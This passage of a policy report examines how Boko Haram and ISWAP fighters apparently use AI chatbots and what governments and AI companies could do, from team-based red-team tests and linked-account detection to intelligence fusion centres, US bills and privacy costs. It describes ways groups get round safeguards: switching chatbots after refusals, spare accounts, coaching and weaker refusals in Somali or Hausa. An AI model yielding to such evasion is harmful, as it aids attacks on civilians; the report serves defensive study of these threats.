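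ISWAP also has reasons not to try. It taxes the Muslim civilians in its territory and promises them safety, and an infectious disease would spread among them and its own fighters. This concern is weaker for a chemical weapon, which would be easier to confine to one place. ISWAP also already captures weapons and overruns bases with conventional attacks, and a slow, dangerous project would take specialists away from that work. But leaders don't always weigh these risks and drawbacks, and Shekau killed civilians indiscriminately.

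AI companies guard against chemical and biological misuse more strictly than any other kind, which is another obstacle for a group that relies on hosted chatbots. Users may still find ways around these safeguards, and The Decoder reports that Anthropic has acknowledged that jailbreaks will probably never be eliminated completely.

The Decoder also reports that some researchers worry more about specialised AI systems for the life sciences than about chatbots, which mostly make existing knowledge easier to find. The specialised systems are probably a smaller concern in Borno for now, because users need some knowledge of biology to query them or use the results. That could change if a general chatbot became able to operate them for its user.

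The reasons to doubt Boko Haram's ability to carry out such attacks are stronger than the evidence that it wants to. A biological attack by the group looks very unlikely in the near future. A crude chemical attack seems more plausible, since ISWAP is part of Islamic State, which has carried out such attacks. But Islamic State did so before chatbots existed, so help from people who had worked on its chemical weapons might matter more than a chatbot's.

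### Does the fear of catastrophe crowd out everyday misuse?

Juelich thinks public discussion focuses too much on chemical and biological weapons. She told the Washington Examiner that this emphasis overlooks how extremist groups actually use AI, and that researchers have mostly studied what models could do in theory. She wants governments and companies to focus on the "operational middle ground", where AI helps groups solve routine problems.

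This is consistent with her warning about chemical and biological weapons and her part in the Belfer paper. She can think both that catastrophic misuse is a real danger and that people have neglected the misuse already happening. She argues in part that governments should understand how groups use AI for routine problems before those groups develop something more dangerous.

Sean Lawson (2026), in *The 9/11 Lesson for AI?*, criticizes the focus on catastrophe more harshly. In its August review of the 9/11 Commission's report, the House Intelligence Committee warned of "Black Swan" AI risks, meaning rare and extreme events. Lawson argues that in the late 1990s, similar predictions of technological doom helped distract the United States from the growing threat of jihadist terrorism, and that officials are now repeating the mistake with AI.

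The history supports part of this. The September 11 hijackers used ordinary means, and a government watching only for exotic weapons could have missed them. But the attack was itself rare and extreme, so it is an odd example to use against preparing for rare and extreme events. It is better evidence that a catastrophe doesn't require a new kind of weapon.

Brobst's figures support this. In 2015, gunmen killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, and Islamic State's attackers killed 130 in Paris. Brobst attributes much of the gap to knowledge, planning and logistics, all of which AI can help with. The Paris attacks would have passed the Belfer paper's threshold for deaths without any chemical or biological weapon. Everyday planning help from AI could therefore contribute to a catastrophe as well as to many small attacks.

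Small attacks can also add up without passing such a threshold. ISWAP's 92 attacks in 2025 killed 384 people, about four per attack. Even if a chatbot had helped with every attack, a typical one would have killed far too few people to count as a major event. A regulator who looked only at incidents above the threshold could miss a group that killed hundreds of people in a year.

The two concerns compete for some resources. A filter that blocks questions about viruses won't block questions about captured rifles, and a company needs different experts to test for each. Brobst wants companies to hire specialists in conventional weapons alongside their CBRN staff and to give the two threats similar importance. In War on the Rocks, Brian Fishman, who co-founded a company that sells safety tools to AI developers, says he doesn't consider help for terrorists the most profound risk from AI but thinks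 it deserves more attention than it gets.

They compete much less when a company is trying to identify its users, because it can close an account linked to ISWAP whatever the user has asked. Everyday questions might even be more useful for finding these accounts, because a group asks far more of them. An AI unit that lost its accounts over questions about trenches would also find it harder to ask that company's AI about chemical weapons later.

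## What governments and AI companies could do

Byman writes in an editor's note that Juelich's Lawfare article proposes steps for governments and technology companies. On the September podcast with Byman and colleagues, she named the steps she thought most realistic. She wants AI providers to meet minimum safety standards, so that a refusal from one isn't "simply an invitation to try another one". She also wants companies to test their safeguards against organised, trained groups, and to pool what they see with what governments know. Security agencies, she says, should find out which groups are getting AI training, and from whom.

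Each proposal responds to something former members described: switching chatbots after a refusal, getting coaching, spreading accounts over several companies, and learning from foreign visitors. The proposals make some sense even if AI helped Boko Haram only a little, but how much money and inconvenience they justify depends a lot more on how much it helped.

### Testing against a team

Published tests mostly measure what one tester can get from a chatbot with a single question or over several hours. When the July study came out, Juelich called for tests against "trained groups that share methods, switch accounts and keep coming back", HSToday reported. A company could give ten testers a coach, several accounts each and a shared record of what had worked, and tell them to return after every ban. Unlike a refusal rate, this test would show how many accounts the team lost before getting a useful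 answer, and whether the company's own investigators noticed that the accounts were connected.

The team should include Hausa speakers. Bacon said on the podcast that early research had found much lower refusal rates in Somali, which has relatively little text for companies to train on. Juelich found that the models score fairly high in Hausa, especially on accuracy. If their refusals are weaker in Hausa too, a fighter could get a good answer more easily by switching to it. Boko Haram's members apparently typed mostly in English and Arabic, so this may not have mattered yet.

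Ten people working for three months at $15,000 a month each would cost $450,000, which a large AI company can easily afford. Deciding what to do with the results is harder, since a full record of a successful test would help future attackers. The GAO redacted its results and gave them to the companies on request, according to ABC News. That seems right, though it means outsiders can't check whether a company fixed anything.

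A single test also goes out of date quickly. Heath describes two academic exercises, one from West Point in 2024 with 2,250 requests and another in 2025 with 3,840. Both found that safeguards failed at meaningful rates, and nobody has repeated either one. Heath wants regular exercises that include terrorism specialists from outside the companies.

*Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors* (Czerwinsky and Macdonald, 2026), written for VOX-Pol, a research network on online extremism, compares how jihadists, the extreme right, violent misogynists and nihilistic extremists use AI. It concludes that generic tests miss differences between these groups in language, symbols and purpose. Czerwinsky and Macdonald want developers to test for each kind of user and publish the results in system cards and transparency reports.

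Their examples suit propaganda better than combat, because fighters' questions about combat seldom contain slogans or symbols. But the general idea works well here. A test built from Juelich's interviews would copy how an AI unit operates, which matters more than the words it uses.

### Finding accounts that belong together

Bans do little to a group with spare accounts. In the earlier illustration, someone with five accounts had about a 95 percent chance of eventually getting an answer. If the company closed all five at the first ban, the chance would drop to about 45 percent. If it searched once after that ban and had only a 50 percent chance of finding each of the other four, the chance would still be about 81 percent. To make bans much more effective, a company has to find linked accounts reliably and stop the group from opening new ones.

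Accounts can share a payment card, a recovery phone number, a device or an internet address. Suppose a company compares one banned account with a million honest ones, and each honest account has a 1 in 10,000 chance of matching it on any given trait. Relying on a single match would wrongly link about 100 people to ISWAP, while requiring matches on two independent traits would reduce the expected number to 0.01.

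Internet addresses are a poor trait to use in Nigeria because mobile networks often put many customers behind the same address, and VPNs do the same for unrelated users in different countries. Payment details are better, and Boko Haram paid for subscriptions.

Companies could go further and check every customer's identity. This would stop someone from opening 20 accounts under invented names, but Boko Haram could still use accounts opened by contacts abroad who have valid passports. Nigeria already requires people to link their SIM cards to national identity numbers, and armed groups there still use phones.

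Requiring identification from every customer would cut off honest people without papers, including some of the millions who fled the war. A narrower rule would require it only from customers who want detailed help with weapons or explosives, though this wouldn't catch questions about motorcycles. Few customers need such help, and a gunsmith or a mine-clearance charity could reasonably accept the requirement.

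### Sharing between companies

Each company saw only part of Boko Haram's activity. Heath proposes a permanent pipeline through which AI companies and governments would submit signs of terrorist misuse, such as jailbreak patterns, and specialists would check them and send warnings back. The industry's existing database holds terrorist images and videos but not these signs. Czerwinsky and Macdonald also want researchers and violence-prevention workers to contribute, which would give companies a regular way to receive findings like Juelich's.

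Parts of this already exist. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism set up a group for sharing signals early in 2026, and the Frontier Model Forum brings together developers of leading models, though it doesn't focus on terrorism. Building on these would be much quicker than starting a new body.

Sharing information about banned users can also spread mistakes. Suppose six companies each wrongly ban one honest user in 10,000, independently, and everyone uses all six. Almost nobody would lose access to all six services. If every company automatically copied the others' bans, about six people in 10,000 would lose access to them all, or 60,000 out of 100 million. A company should therefore treat a rival's warning as a reason to investigate, and let users appeal bans. These steps would require more staff and give Boko Haram more time before its next account is closed.

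### The fusion centre

*Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) proposes the most ambitious version of this, a standing AI Threat Fusion Center where American intelligence agencies and AI companies would exchange secret information. Agencies would tell companies what particular groups are trying to do, and companies would report suspicious patterns, dangerous prompts and evidence of foreign misuse. The centre would also test models using classified knowledge of real threats.

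Hersman told the Washington Examiner that the relevant information "sits in very different locations", and that interviews like Juelich's become far more valuable when combined with other intelligence. Sharing information could help both agencies and AI companies. An agency might know a foreign trainer's email address but not that he pays for chatbots, while the company might have his account but no reason to suspect him.

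Hersman acknowledges several obstacles to her proposal. Security clearances are slow and would go only to American citizens, so most company staff would see summaries with the secrets removed. Rival companies worry that sharing information could violate competition law. A company that passes on a sensitive weapons finding could also face criminal liability under export-control rules, so staying silent is often safer. Hersman suggests legal protection for companies that share information in good faith, and a barrier to stop officials from using that information to punish them.

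Companies have a recent reason to want that barrier. On 12 June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to take down Mythos 5 and Fable 5 over a jailbreak that the company called narrow, and access did not return until 30 June. Companies will probably report fewer weaknesses if they expect to lose their main product for doing so.

The proposal has two drawbacks as a response to Boko Haram. Hersman would start with biological risks and give priority to CBRN weapons, so the centre might spend years on those before it looked at captured rifles. She would also exclude identifiable user logs to protect privacy, so the centre could see that three companies had received similar questions but could not easily tell whether the same people had asked them.

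Companies could get round the second drawback by using a shared secret key to turn phone numbers and payment details into codes. Matching codes would show that companies had a customer in common without revealing a name. Anyone who got hold of the key could recover the phone numbers by trying every possible number, but the method would preserve most of Hersman's privacy limit and still let the centre recognise scattered misuse as one pattern, as Juelich wants.

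The centre also wouldn't work without people who can understand the information it receives. Bacon said that the average terrorism analyst can't follow both a group and the technology, and that US intelligence agencies need staff whose job is to follow AI. People with those skills can earn six or seven figures elsewhere, but hiring a few of them would still be cheaper and faster than building the centre.

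### What Congress is considering

Senator Hassan takes over the Senate Homeland Security Committee in January and has promised that one of its first hearings will cover AI risks. Mascaro reports that Hassan, responding to the GAO report, said a major attack planned with AI is "a question of when — not if" unless Congress acts. Senators could use the hearing to ask each company how many accounts linked to terrorist organisations it has found and closed. Companies do look for misuse of their models. ABC News reports that a leading AI company disclosed in September that users in Yemen had tried and failed to use its model to build missiles.

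*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious bills on frontier AI that existed by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies.

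The effect of any of these measures on Boko Haram would depend largely on what the regulator decided to test. The July version of the FRONTIER Act dealt with catastrophic risk through audits, risk assessments and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A model could do very well on tests for catastrophic risk and still help somebody plan a raid on an army base. Approval before release also happens only once, while an armed group's AI unit keeps asking questions for years afterwards. The most useful provision for Borno would be incident reporting, if the regulator counted a company's discovery of a terrorist group's accounts as an incident.

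The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This provision seems aimed more at AI agents that do damage themselves than at chatbots that answer fighters' questions. Responsibility for advice is also difficult to prove. Jonathan Hall, who reviews Britain's terrorism laws, thinks a link between developers' conduct and terrorist offences will mostly be "impossible to prove", according to the technology news site DIGIT. A civil claim needs less proof than a prosecution, but a bereaved family in Borno would still have to show that a particular chatbot's answer contributed to a particular attack.

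A much smaller bill deals with terrorism directly. The Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act would make the Department of Homeland Security publish a yearly assessment of terrorist groups' use of AI, according to the Office of Sen. Rick Scott's *Sen. Rick Scott Introduces Legislation to Track Terrorist Organizations* (2026). The House version reached the Senate in November 2025 and is waiting in the committee that Hassan will chair, as LegiScan's *US HB1736* (2025) records. Heath objects that the bill would only monitor the problem, since it would give developers no new duties. The bill also concerns threats to the United States, while Boko Haram mostly kills people around Lake Chad.

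Still, a yearly assessment would cost little, and it would push agencies to collect the evidence that Juelich says is missing. In March, Pfluger (2026) had already asked the GAO to examine what is known about how AI has changed terrorists' abilities, and to examine how agencies work with technology companies to counter them. The GAO's covert tests don't answer either question.

All these bills will expire when the current Congress ends in early January, unless it passes them first. Hassan's hearings are therefore more likely to influence later versions of the bills.

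The White House can move faster. According to Hashim and colleagues, its SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Those auditors could run a test against a trained team without waiting for a law. But the administration's pre-release review of models is voluntary, and Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand's office complains in *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026) that its standards for judging national security risk are opaque, which would make it hard for companies to prepare.

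Of the institutions Heath compared, only the EU AI Office can fine companies heavily and compel them to give it access to their models. But the EU's code of practice for AI models doesn't list terrorism as a separate risk. Adding it might be the quickest way to get the minimum standards Juelich wants, which she doubts companies would agree on without governments.

### Washington and Beijing

American law cannot determine which safeguards DeepSeek applies for a user in Borno, so the calls for US-China action that Chow reported are worth taking seriously.

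The two governments agree that Boko Haram and ISWAP are terrorist groups, although they often disagree about who is a terrorist. Both sit on the UN Security Council committee that added Boko Haram to its sanctions list in 2014 and ISWAP in 2020. China also has its own reasons to care. Suspected Boko Haram fighters kidnapped ten Chinese workers in northern Cameroon in May 2014.

A modest agreement between the United States and China could commit each government to make its companies refuse the same few kinds of request and to share details of accounts held by groups on the UN list. Keeping to that list would matter because China has called peaceful critics terrorists, and American companies would rightly refuse to help find them. Exchanging jailbreaks would be harder, because each government would be showing a rival how to defeat its own companies' safeguards and might suspect the rival of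 holding back its best jailbreaks.

Such an agreement would do little about open-weight models that people have already downloaded, but it would cover the hosted services that former members described using.

### Trainers, laptops and connections

Nigeria can go after the people and equipment that brought AI to the camps. The trainers are probably the best target. A few visiting trainers taught dozens of commanders and kept helping them for years, so stopping one would do more than seizing a laptop. They presumably crossed a border to reach the camps, so Chad, Niger and Cameroon would need to help stop them. But Niger announced in 2025 that it was leaving the region's joint military force.

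Soldiers can make better use of the laptops they capture, whereas trying to keep laptops out of northeast Nigeria would be hopeless and very unfair to everyone else who needs one. If soldiers preserve a machine from a bomb-maker's camp and quickly send any email addresses and payment names to the AI companies, the companies can close those accounts and search for related ones. Speed matters because the group will probably abandon the accounts once it knows the laptop is gone. Companies would need to check such requests, since an official could slip in a journalist's address.

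Boko Haram has increasingly used mobile money and cryptocurrency, and Nigeria's rules against terrorist financing have critical gaps, according to GNET. Closing those gaps would be worthwhile for many reasons, but it probably wouldn't stop the group from buying a $20 AI subscription. That payment is far too small to alarm a bank, particularly if a contact abroad makes it. Investigators would do better to start from a known account and trace the card used to pay for it.

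Cutting off the internet is the crudest option. In 2013 the Nigerian military shut down mobile phone service in Borno, Yobe and Adamawa for months, and the movement's deadliest years came soon afterwards. The shutdown may have helped, but the group could clearly fight without phones. It also left residents unable to call for help when fighters arrived.

Satellite internet can be cut off more precisely, by disabling individual terminals. SpaceX said in October 2025 that it had disabled more than 2,500 Starlink terminals near suspected scam compounds in Myanmar, and it could presumably disable one in a Boko Haram camp if someone supplied the location. But an army that knew the location might prefer to watch or attack the camp.

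Military pressure can also lead a group to restrict its own use of technology. Bacon said that heavy American air strikes in Somalia have made al-Shabaab monitor its members' phone and internet use for fear of detection, and that this will hinder its use of AI as well. But nobody would start an air war just to keep a group from using chatbots.

A gentler approach is to persuade members of the AI units to leave. Each defector deprives the group of scarce skills and may give the authorities account names. But *Maximising Impact of Defection Programming in the Lake Chad Basin* (2025), from the German peace research institute BICC, warns that reintegration measures imposed from outside put lives at risk, and that programmes must address the concerns of the communities that take people back. If a bomb-maker who knows about ChatGPT gets a generous deal, the victims' families could see it as a reward.

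The African Union's continental AI strategy, adopted in 2024, says "non-authorised and maleficent actors" should not be able to access AI systems. Mwale points out that the strategy is not binding, doesn't make counter-terrorism a priority and gives little detail on how to carry out its security aims. Even a binding strategy would be hard to enforce, because the companies involved are American and Chinese. African governments would have more influence if they negotiated with those companies together, and testing in African languages would be a sensible first request.

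### What ordinary users would lose

Blocking all of northeast Nigeria would barely affect Boko Haram's AI units, because their laptops came with VPNs, though it would be the easiest step for a nervous company to take. The block would mainly affect students, nurses, mechanics and aid workers who use a chatbot honestly and have no reason to hide where they are. They have few alternatives in a region short of teachers and doctors.

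Stricter filters for Hausa or Kanuri would be less drastic but could have a similar effect. If a filter flags every question about engines, radios or roads near Lake Chad, it will mostly block people who are trying to repair something or travel safely. Companies should measure these wrong refusals in the same tests that measure dangerous answers, because a chatbot could otherwise get a perfect score by refusing everyone.

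Looking for a militant group's AI unit by its pattern of questions would also reduce users' privacy, because a company has to keep conversations for weeks and examine them, and people tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and debts. A company can easily defend following up a known ISWAP account, but not scanning every conversation in Nigeria and passing the results to a government.

Guariglia (2026), in a statement for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, opposes governments' use of generative AI for mass surveillance, partly because secrecy stops the public and lawmakers from learning when the models make mistakes. The same objection would apply to a fusion centre, where almost everything would be classified. Subrahmanian and Byman expect AI to strengthen counter-terrorism, often at substantial risk to privacy and civil liberties, and want democracies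 to build in oversight.

Bacon described cameras across Mogadishu, Somalia's capital, that use AI to track vehicles, number plates and drivers, and said they have suppressed al-Shabaab's car bombings there. That is a big benefit, probably larger than any from a better chatbot filter. Somalia's government was also about to start using AI to monitor Somali-language social media. Bacon said such systems don't stay limited to terrorism and are already becoming tools of political repression, with no outside company in a position to object. Armed groups exploit the grievances that repression creates, and abuses by the security forces in northeast Nigeria already help Boko Haram recruit.
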